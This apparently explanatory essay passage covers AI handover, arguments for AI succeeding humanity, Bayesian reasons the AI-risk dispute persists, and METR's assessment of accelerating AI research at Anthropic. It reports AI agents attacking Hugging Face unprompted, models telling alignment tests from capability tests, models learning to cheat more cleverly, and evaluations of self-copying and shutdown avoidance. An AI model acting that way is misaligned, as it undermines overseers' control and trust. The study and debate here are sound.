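Obsolete accepts that if robots became better surgeons in every respect, it could become unethical to let people operate when a robot was available. But a patient can refuse a robot surgeon without binding anyone else, whereas a court binds people who never agreed to its methods. Obsolete similarly distinguishes individuals who hand particular decisions to machines from a small group of technologists who do so for everyone, permanently.

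The court example suggests a practical test. People keep authority over a system as long as they can understand its decisions well enough to disagree, can reverse those decisions, and can replace the system without its permission. A human signature alone doesn't meet this test. Ball proposes that people should be able to trace high-stakes AI actions back to a responsible human or a human-controlled organisation. That would establish whom to blame for a bad ruling, but the judge with 14 seconds would formally meet Ball's requirement. Amodei's distinction is real, but courts and legislatures would have to keep enforcing it despite competitive pressure to save time.

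### Letting AI govern once it is better

The case for AI government often begins with self-driving cars. Supporters told Mills that if the evidence shows these cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, or not at all. Governments' mistakes also kill people, for example through wars and famines. If an AI could prevent those deaths, more people would die if humans insisted on staying in control, and those people might not have thought human control was worth dying for.

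Scott Alexander, a widely read writer on AI and philosophy, defends a conditional version of this view. According to Teslo, if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. He calls this option "God", the most extreme of several. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, lists five such visions by name, including a "Parliament of Angels" and a "Night Watchman". In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from force and fraud, so an AI limited to that role would leave people far more to decide than Alexander's "God" would.

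Teslo doubts that people could ever establish that such a system was benevolent. The comparison with cars also has a weakness. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths per mile is better, so statistics can show which driver is safer. No similar score exists for governments, because people disagree about how much freedom to give up for safety, or how much the rich owe the poor. An AI could prove that it was better at achieving a goal, but this wouldn't settle which goal people should give it.

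A mistake might also be permanent. Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian reprint of a New York Times column, asks Americans to imagine a button that would make China far more powerful than the United States. In return they would get new medicines, cheap energy and enough wealth that they might never have to work, but they would permanently give up control. Klein thinks AI developers are offering a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place. Many people would hesitate to press the button even if they expected to be treated well, which suggests that they value control for its own sake as well as for what it gets them.

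Alexander's supporters could reply that a fully aligned AI would know this and would leave people as much control as they wanted. That is a good answer if the AI is aligned. But everything would then depend on people correctly judging whether it is aligned before they gave up the power to correct a mistaken judgement.

Even if a handover to AI succeeded, people might achieve less themselves. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, describes a friend who had never speedrun the game Pokémon Blue but set its computer-assisted world record after a couple of days of prompting Claude. An AI government could similarly produce better laws while citizens took less part in making them. Others think people would adapt. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone, but he told the comedian Jon Stewart that he believed in the promised utopia. Klein reports that Coxon expects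 such a world to have no jobs, with everyone living on a share of what machines produce.

### AI as humanity's successor

Some people would go further and let AI replace humanity. In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains, expected humanity to fight over whether to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines vastly more intelligent than people. Cosmists would regard building them as their highest purpose, while Terrans would refuse to risk being exterminated by them. He also described a group who would try to avoid the choice by merging with machines.

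De Garis thought the split would lead to a war that could kill billions of people later this century. Terrans would have to attack before the artilects existed, because afterwards they would be too weak to win. Cosmists would expect this and prepare. The two sides could understand each other and still fight, since a Cosmist could accept that artilects might exterminate people and still think them worth building. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists himself, although the prospect of war horrified him. He based his forecast of billions of deaths on extrapolation from past wars, which is a poor way to predict a conflict with no precedent. The actual dispute has also divided people less neatly than he predicted, since most people who build AI today want humanity to survive, and many of those who fear it most work for the companies building it.

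Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly took something like the Cosmist side in an argument with Musk. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, recounts it in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in the universe's evolution, and that it would almost certainly turn out well if people didn't try to stop or enslave it. When Musk worried about what would happen to humanity, Page accused him of being "specieist", meaning he favoured humans merely because of their species. Accounts differ on whether this was in 2013 or 2015, and most of what the public knows comes from Musk and Tegmark, not Page. Musk has since given the argument as a reason for founding OpenAI.

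Musk now sounds closer to Page. Teslo reports that he has called humanity a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer's main operating system, and that he would count it as a success if superintelligence went on to reach other stars. She finds the same image in *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that presents being replaced as humanity's purpose. Teslo thinks few people hold this view, but says she has heard others in San Francisco call human extinction acceptable if something better followed.

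Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his pioneering work on reinforcement learning, has given the most systematic argument for succession. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no single authority or agreed view decides how the world should be run. He also argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AI or technologically enhanced people will inevitably take over from humans as they are now. In a 2023 talk, he had urged his audience to prepare for succession and not resist it.

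The fourth step is open to doubt because the most intelligent people do not generally run the world today, though that may not be a good guide to how beings that surpass everyone by a wide margin would fare. The first step is a claim about politics, and an enforceable treaty could make it false. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen, not whether people should welcome it. On that question, Sutton says people can choose to see AI as their offspring and be proud of what it achieves.

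Parents usually accept that their children will outlive them and live differently. If machines had experiences and relationships, it would be hard to argue that these mattered less than human ones just because of what the machines were made of. But nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences. If they don't, a universe full of them might contain nobody to enjoy it. Parents also don't normally expect their children to push them aside while they are still alive, and most people have never agreed to have AI successors.

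The philosopher Bernard Williams answered the charge of speciesism in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who concluded that their part of the universe would go better if they removed humanity. He thought a human who sided with them because they were impartial would have misunderstood what morality is for. He argued that people's values grew out of human life, so loyalty to humanity isn't a prejudice like racism. This is a better defence of Ball's human chauvinism than an appeal to who built civilisation. It won't persuade someone who thinks morality should be impartial between all beings that can suffer or flourish, and no experiment could settle the disagreement.

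### Whether anyone has a stable alternative

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks rejecting handover is much easier than avoiding it. He accepts that Amodei's denial matches Amodei's earlier public statements. But he argues that every proposed alternative he knows of either leads to something worse or would soon fall apart. He says AI companies know that people don't want handover, so their leaders talk about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps helped by wiser AI, will think of a solution. He concludes that not building superintelligence is the only way to avoid handover without ending up with something at least as bad.

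The November statements support much of this. Amodei said that people should govern through legitimate democratic processes, but he did not say how they would keep control of systems that understood every issue better than they did. Wang called for the industry to leave its "default path". According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang gave no hint of an alternative and never said that Meta would slow down.

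Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, wants people to use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks the current path will not achieve this, because control would have to improve faster than capability. His plan therefore needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

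Altman and Brockman's proposal to limit how far superintelligence exceeds people is probably the most direct answer to Mowshowitz. People might keep authority over systems somewhat more capable than themselves, as they do over expert advisers. But a company or country that secretly exceeded the limit could gain a large advantage, so the limit would need much the same monitoring and enforcement as a ban, for as long as people wanted to stay in charge. Each time developers raised the limit, people would have to reassess whether they could still overrule the systems.

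## Why shared evidence has not settled the dispute about risk

People who argue about superintelligence have all heard about the attack on Hugging Face and can all see how quickly new models improve, but they still disagree enormously about how likely disaster is. Their disagreement doesn't mean that somebody must be dishonest or foolish. A famous theorem seems to suggest otherwise, but it depends on conditions that this dispute doesn't meet.

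### When honest people should agree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann considered two people who each estimate how likely something is. Each may have seen evidence that the other hasn't. He proved that their estimates must be equal if three conditions hold:

- Before seeing any evidence, they assigned the same probabilities to everything relevant, including how the evidence might turn out.
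- Both revise their estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.
- Their estimates are common knowledge, so each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

People don't need to show each other their evidence to agree about a risk. Suppose Ann thinks a model is 60% likely to be safe, and Bob, who is as careful as she is, says 20%. She can infer from his figure that he has probably seen something bad, so she should lower hers. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two such people can reach agreement by announcing their estimates in turn.

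The first condition clearly fails for superintelligence. People who think of it as another technology, like electricity, will start with a low estimate of the risk of disaster, while people who think of it as the arrival of a more capable species will start with a high one. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no track record to show which comparison is better. The third condition fails too, because executives often announce policies without giving probabilities, and the probabilities people do give cover different events. Nobody follows Bayes' rule perfectly either, but the dispute could last even if everyone did.

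### One test, two readings

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. After each test result, a person multiplies the odds that a model is safe by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(result if safe) / P(result if unsafe)

Suppose two people each think a model is 50% likely to be safe, which is odds of 1 to 1, and expect a safe model to pass a certain test 95% of the time. The first thinks an unsafe model would pass only 20% of the time, so each pass multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. After three passes, her odds are about 107 to 1, and she is 99% sure the model is safe. The second thinks an unsafe model would recognise the test and behave well, and so also pass 95% of the time. Each pass multiplies his odds by 1, so after three passes he is still at 50%.

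They would still disagree if the model failed its first test. The first person's estimate would drop to about 6%, while the second person's would again stay at 50%. Both start with the same estimate and apply the same formula to the same data, but they disagree about what the test measures.

Earlier results had shown that people with different starting estimates will eventually agree if they see enough evidence and know how likely each observation is under each hypothesis. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz proved that even slight uncertainty about how to interpret the evidence can leave people far apart forever, depending on the form that uncertainty takes.

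A third person in the example could be unsure which of the first two is right about the test. If she gives each view a 50% chance, three passes raise her confidence that the model is safe to about 66%, and further passes can never raise it above 67%. If she gives only a 10% chance to the view that unsafe models pass as often as safe ones, her limit is about 91%. More passes would not close the gap between those limits, because every pass fits both a safe model and an unsafe one that can pass the test.

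Evidence about the test itself would help more. Researchers could deliberately train unsafe models and count how many pass, though a sceptic could always reply that a more capable model would be better at passing than these. There is already some reason to take doubts about the test seriously. METR's *Notas de investigación* summarise a November 2026 study in which Uzay Girit and colleagues found that recent models can increasingly tell tests of alignment from tests of capability.

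### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tested whether long discussion could resolve the disagreement about risk. In spring 2023 it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 who were sceptical, and gave them eight weeks to identify the questions behind their disagreement. The concerned participants were specialists in AI or related risks, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

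| | Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group moved by 5 percentage points, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. At the end, the concerned group's median was still more than 150 times the other group's.

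They agreed on more than these figures show. Both groups put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes less severe than extinction, such as very low wellbeing, the sceptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's to 40%. So the sceptics also thought AI could do harm, but they expected the world to change more slowly, with more time for people to adapt.

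The groups also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Sceptics generally wanted to see demonstrations of AI seeking power or progress towards lethal technologies, while the concerned group cared more about whether alignment research would succeed.

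The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, which partly answers the sceptics' question about power. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, takes the attack very seriously but thinks it differed from a real takeover attempt, because the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of lectures he gave in Toronto). The question about copying and avoiding shutdown is also still open, since OpenAI regained control of its agents. The concerned group has found little reassurance in the evidence on alignment. Christiano says that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

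Even a clear answer might not bring the groups together. Suppose both agreed that an incident was three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the concerned group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise from 20% to about 43%, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to about 0.36%. The gap in percentage points would more than double. The sceptics would need about five independent incidents of that strength to reach the concerned group's original 20%.

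### What guests on a podcast disagreed about

The institute's participants knew they were supposed to find the source of their disagreement. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for it in conversations where nobody had that aim. They first circulated the study in December 2025, and their September 2026 version covers the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many leading AI researchers and executives.

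Koçak and her co-authors used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic conclusions about extinction with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that could not both be true. Of 9,182 pairs, 7,526 had conclusions that contradicted each other.

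Some disagreements were consequences of others, so the study focused on the root disagreements, which would remain even if people settled the rest.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements about extinction | Share expected from how often guests used such premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

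Disagreements came from forecasts more than twice as often as from values, and even more often from claims about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control superintelligence, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI capabilities will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could contain a failure before it became irreversible.

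Guests seldom disagreed about what current models had done, just as the two people in the example of the three tests agreed that the model had passed. The guests disagreed about what this implied for later models.

The study drew on guests from one podcast, who do not represent all developers and may not say what they really value in an interview. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but that check did not cover the later step of deciding which disagreements were fundamental. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion by a very different method. Both studies asked about the chance of disaster, and people who agree on that might still want different futures.

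Koçak and colleagues conclude that new evidence and research could narrow disagreements about forecasts and causes, but they warn that these disagreements could also harden into matters of identity. Events in late 2026 gave some indication of which was happening.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic

METR based its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on 11 weeks inside the company, between August and October 2026. Its researchers had access to internal test scores, staff surveys and information about computing power, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

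Their main public evidence is an index that combines many capability tests into one score. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate also drew on its other evidence, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next year, but was unsure of this because its view had changed several times as it learned more.

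METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But people still direct the work, and according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet the pace of progress only doubled. Either the employees overestimated how much the model helped, or something else, such as the time experiments take to run, slows research.

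#### Why readers drew different conclusions

The estimate depends a lot on how one analyses the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and a figure of 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but by different reasoning. He argues that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability rather than a lasting increase in speed. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replies that the scores were never METR's main evidence, just the main evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. Rodriguez describes both arguments in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

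Under the assumptions of Aumann's theorem, it wouldn't matter that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, because readers could learn all they needed from METR's conclusion. In practice, that conclusion persuades only readers who trust METR to interpret evidence as they would. People at METR don't always interpret evidence the same way themselves. In July, Kwa (2026) argued that AI had more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's output, because the company's staff were producing eight times as much code per day as before 2025, but colleagues at METR saw the same figure and disagreed.

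Anthropic and METR also read one result differently. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Its August risk report said that progress had sped up by "less than a factor of 2", so the company had not reached the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic later stated in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the threshold.

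### Who changed their mind

The table lists people who stated a view both before and after the incidents or METR's report. It draws on Rodriguez and Mowshowitz for Greenblatt's views, Rodriguez for Tadepalli's, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) for McCandlish's.

| Who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researcher | Expected progress to speed up by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | Said he had been seriously wrong and now finds superintelligence within one or two years much more plausible |
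| Karthik Tadepalli, economist | Expected public data to cast doubt on METR's result | Checked the data and came away convinced |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Thought in 2023 that a pause made little sense | Called for pacing in September, after the incidents |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, writer | Already expected rapid acceleration | Changed his view only slightly |
| Sam McCandlish, Anthropic co-founder | Already had access to the company's internal data | Said many of METR's conclusions matched his own |
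| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Trusted competing developers to keep AI in check | Still rejected a joint slowdown on 26 September |
| Jensen Huang, then at Nvidia | Said in August that developers should pace themselves if they felt out of control | Said in September that there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030 |

Christiano changed his mind before METR published anything. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made modern chatbots possible, and later ran safety at the US government's main AI agency. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people at 10–20%, and the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at perhaps 50%, according to Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity*. When he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026, he wrote that he "now" believed there was a meaningful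 risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough* reports.

By November 2026, Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, developers would within a year build superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* adds that he put the chance of disaster at 50% if developers pressed ahead as fast as they could. That is close to his higher figure from 2023, although the conditions are not quite the same. The biggest change is in how soon he expects the danger. One of his reasons is progress in mathematics. He told an audience in Toronto that AI had made more progress in the field in October than people had made in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*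 (2026) reports that he asked what would happen if AI research sped up in the same way.

Other people who were already worried also moved their forecasts earlier. Shlegeris now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now takes 2027 as his baseline for an explosive acceleration. METR's report gave them direct evidence about the speed of progress, but much less about whether people could control what developers built, which is the question LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree on.

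The record has two obvious biases. First, Rodriguez describes those who changed their views as people she trusts, and both she and Mowshowitz take the danger seriously, so they are more likely to notice changes among people who agree with them. Second, the statements from Zuckerberg and Huang date from September and show how the two men reacted to the incidents, but not what they thought of METR's findings.

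People read the Hugging Face attack very differently. Christiano saw most of the steps of a takeover in it, while Huang and Zuckerberg continued to treat safety as something companies could handle by finding and fixing faults. Someone who expects any new technology to cause accidents, and engineers to fix them, has little reason to be alarmed by one that engineers did fix. That person learns about as much from the attack as the second person in the example learned from three passes.

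Mowshowitz thinks some people changed their minds too much in November, partly because they hadn't changed them enough earlier. Employees of AI companies had been warning for months that progress was accelerating, and he wonders why anyone needed METR to confirm it. One answer is that METR seemed more independent than those employees, who had a stake in the matter.

### Money, careers and who joins

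People at AI companies have a financial reason to slant their interpretation of evidence, but it isn't obvious in which direction. A frightening report could lead to regulation, while a report that a company is improving its models twice as fast could attract investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when METR published a report that could do both.

Interests probably influence claims most when the evidence is close to a threshold. With a figure of 1.97, Anthropic could truthfully say in August that progress had not doubled. Its later admission in the share filing deserves more weight than a blog post, because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons may be true, but outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

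But financial interests can't explain the whole dispute. Most of the superforecasters in the 2023 study had no AI company's interests to protect, yet their final risk estimates were still more than a hundred times lower than the specialists'.

Career moves are also an imperfect guide to people's beliefs. The day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Christiano gave a similar warning while joining OpenAI's board, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*. He said he was joining because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk, and that he was not endorsing its safety practices by doing so. The two had similar fears but made opposite decisions because they disagreed about where they could do some good.

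Decisions like these gradually change who works at a company. Suppose 30% of 1,000 qualified researchers think it is safer for careful people to build superintelligence than to leave it to others. If 60% of them join AI companies, and only 5% of the rest do, the companies will employ 180 supporters of that view and 35 opponents. About 84% of these employees will hold a view that 70% of the researchers reject, even if nobody has changed their mind or said anything insincere. These numbers are invented, but Coxon's resignation is an example of the process, since it left Anthropic with one fewer critic on its staff.

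Self-selection affects the other side too. People who think superintelligence will probably kill everyone are more likely to work at organisations that campaign against it, where most of their colleagues agree. So a consensus within Anthropic or MIRI is much weaker evidence than it would be if the same number of people had reached it independently. METR's researchers are more persuasive witnesses to substantial acceleration because they had not expected it.

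### What a quiet 2027 would show

If 2027 passes without superintelligence, Mowshowitz expects some people to say that the warnings were discredited. A year without it would count against the warnings, but not very strongly. Suppose Christiano gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within a year and a sceptic gives it 1%. A year without superintelligence is then about 1.5 times as likely if the sceptic is right as if Christiano is. Someone who initially thought each equally likely to be right would end up giving the sceptic about a 60% chance.

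If superintelligence arrived, the same person would become about 97% confident in Christiano's forecast. But on his view, people might lose control of it soon afterwards, so the strongest evidence would come too late to be much use. His forecast also assumes that developers don't slow down. If they did, a year without superintelligence would fit both forecasts, and each side could reasonably claim to have been right.

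## Whether disagreement about the goal would last

Waiting to see what happens can settle a disagreement about a forecast, but it may do less to settle one about what a good future would be. Differences over values mattered little in the study of Lex Fridman's guests, but that study was about extinction, which nearly everyone opposes. People who expect humanity to survive still have to choose between futures they disagree about, such as one governed by people and one governed by machines.

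A long transition would give rival developers time to work out their disagreement about the goal. If more time and knowledge would lead them to the same answer, they have little reason to fight over the goal today. If they would still disagree, the outcome depends heavily on who holds power when the choice becomes permanent.

### Predicting what people would want

Long before he campaigned for a halt, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligence should begin by working out what humanity would want if people understood more. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B.

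The AI would make similar predictions about everyone, on much harder questions. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had matured together for longer. It would then act on the wishes they would share. People today wouldn't have to debate or vote, because the AI would predict where their debates would lead, but they would have to live with conclusions they hadn't reached themselves.

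Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused wish held by 60%, so the majority would not always prevail. Preventing something would take less agreement than making it happen. Where people's future wishes diverged, the AI would leave the options open, and if those wishes were too chaotic to predict, the whole attempt should fail visibly and safely. Within two days, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about some of these rules because they might make it too hard to replace a poor first design with a better one. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the proposal: it would be extremely difficult to build, and human values might not converge.

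Yudkowsky wanted the programmers who built the system to have no more say than anyone else. They could switch it off before it became irreversible, but not steer it. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He would allow the programmers about three attempts, because a team that kept trying until it liked the outcome would in effect be choosing it. But he accepted that their choice of starting method could have enormous effects, and that several reasonable methods might lead to different results. He also thought 80% of humanity might turn out to want rules that excluded the other 20%.

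One purpose of the proposal was to give people no reason to fight over who built the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were cautious enough to worry about their own mistakes, and asked what advice they would give an atheist American who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, so they would advise him to include all of humanity and not to trust his present opinions. Yudkowsky concluded that he himself should follow the same advice.

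This could appeal to rivals who doubt their own judgement, but not to anyone who simply wants to rule. Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether even the cautious projects would find something to fight over. The projects would also need to trust each other to build the system as promised, which a competitor could not easily check from outside.

### Giving people time to think

The philosopher Toby Ord wants people to do the thinking themselves. His 2020 book *The Precipice* describes a "long reflection", a deliberate pause in which humanity considers what kind of future to build before committing to one. You On AI Field Guide's *The Long Reflection* says the pause might last for centuries and could begin only after humanity had made the risk of catastrophe low enough to endure indefinitely.

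William MacAskill, a moral philosopher, gave a similar reason for patience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compared humanity's values to molten glass, which people can still shape. Stein explains in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* that MacAskill thinks future generations will probably have more insight than people today, so people today should not lock in their own judgements for them. MacAskill told the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. If he is right that nobody has a convincing picture of such a society, that is a good reason not to choose one in a hurry.

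A long reflection would require everyone, including people already sure of the answer, to put off irreversible decisions. If there were a 1% chance each year that some group would break away and impose its own plan, the chance of the reflection lasting 200 years would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the yearly chance of a breakaway would have to fall to about 0.05%.

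Only a very powerful authority could restrain everyone that reliably for so long, and it might be able to impose its own plan. So people would have to restrain the authority too. If superintelligence arrived before the reflection began, its developer would probably be the first to hold such power and would have to give the system instructions in the meantime. Even an instruction to keep the peace and change nothing else would favour people who liked the world as it was.

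### Better information and better advice

Perhaps people would come to agree without any special plan. The fullest examination of this hope is *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's essay for the research organisation Forethought on whether people would agree about the good or at least strike bargains. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that many apparently moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. AI advisers could correct such mistakes and point out flaws in people's reasoning. They might also be much better at ethics than people are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that even the most celebrated human philosophers are barely capable of doing philosophy.

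Wealth might also help, because a person's selfish wants usually become less urgent as they get richer, while a wish to help others can absorb almost any amount of money. In a world made immensely rich by AI, even a weak wish to do good might guide most spending. What billionaires give away today offers little support for this argument. Forethought estimates that they give about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion they could earn annually from their $16 trillion. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit, because someone could always want another thousand years of pleasure or another galaxy to own.

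#### When people agree on the facts and want different things

Suppose two people agree about every detail of two possible futures. In the first, minds feel constant bliss but have no projects or wishes of their own. In the second, people choose their own lives and often find them difficult. Someone who values only pleasure prefers the first, and someone who values people getting what they want may prefer the second. Neither has made a factual mistake. People can use Bayes' rule to revise their estimates of what a future would contain, but not to decide how much bliss is worth compared with choice.

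Today these two people would agree about many policies, because good health and freedom from poverty help with almost any aim. Their agreement could end once technology had provided those things and they had to decide what to do next. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk. People who start together and head in slightly different directions will still be close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

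Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Such pressure might weaken if advanced technology let groups live without one another's trade or approval.

The spread of democracy and the abolition of slavery may be weaker evidence than they seem that humanity gradually learns what is right. People today judge the past by the values that won, so they would probably see progress whichever values had won. Economic changes may also have favoured liberal values, and may stop doing so once human labour has little economic value. Many past reforms succeeded because the people who suffered could protest, which the roughly 200 million chickens that humans kill each day cannot do. Developers might even design digital workers that never complained,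 even if they were mistreated.

#### Advisers who share their users' views

AI advice could preserve these differences. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry out a programme, not whether it is a mistake. People might do the same with AI. A religious community could train an adviser to reason only within its scripture, while an environmental group could train one to treat wild nature as sacred. Such advisers could correct their users' factual errors and still make them more confident in their original values. If each one helped train its successor, those values could last through many generations of increasingly capable advisers.

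An adviser without such limits might not lead people to agree either. A person could learn that after a million years of thought they would care no more about their partner than about a stranger, and decide to ignore the result. Forethought suspects that many people would see their ideal, fully reflective selves as undesirably alien. This is a guess, since no one has tested it with advisers far wiser than people, but current behaviour supports it. Few people act as though they were deeply ignorant about morality and eager to learn more.

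Whether people would come to agree also depends on whether there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion. If there are, superintelligent advisers might find them and give everyone the same answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely in that case, but they expect the truth to seem strange to most people, who might refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there are no such truths, people may be more willing to follow their considered values, but there is less reason for those values to match. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure would need to agree on which experiences were best and what kinds of minds could have them.

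### How much a remaining disagreement would cost

People who still disagreed on a few points might not mind much if many different futures were nearly ideal. In the series MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, collected from Forethought, one essay argues that the target is much narrower than that. It treats the value of a future as a product of separate factors, each between 0 and 1:

value = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

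The factors might include how people treat digital minds, how much freedom they have and how many good lives the future contains. A future that scored 0.8 on each of ten factors would have only about 11% of the highest possible value. If two groups agreed on nine factors, but each gave the other's ideal future a score of 0.1 on the tenth, each would think the other's future had lost 90% of its value.

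A critic objects in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* that the formula's factors never fall below zero, although a future full of suffering could be worse than no future at all. Including such futures would raise the stakes of a disagreement further. But Moorhouse says in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the highest possible value could still be like the present world without the harm and pain. Many people would regard that as wonderful.

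The target is therefore narrow mainly for people who think that more is always better, with no limit. Someone who would be content with a safe and free human civilisation could accept many different futures. MacAskill once thought that if humanity survived, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. After considering convergence and compromise, he raised his estimate to 5–10%. The increase comes more from compromise than from convergence, since he and Moorhouse still think it unlikely that most people will come to share the correct values and act on them.

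### Why nobody wants to go second

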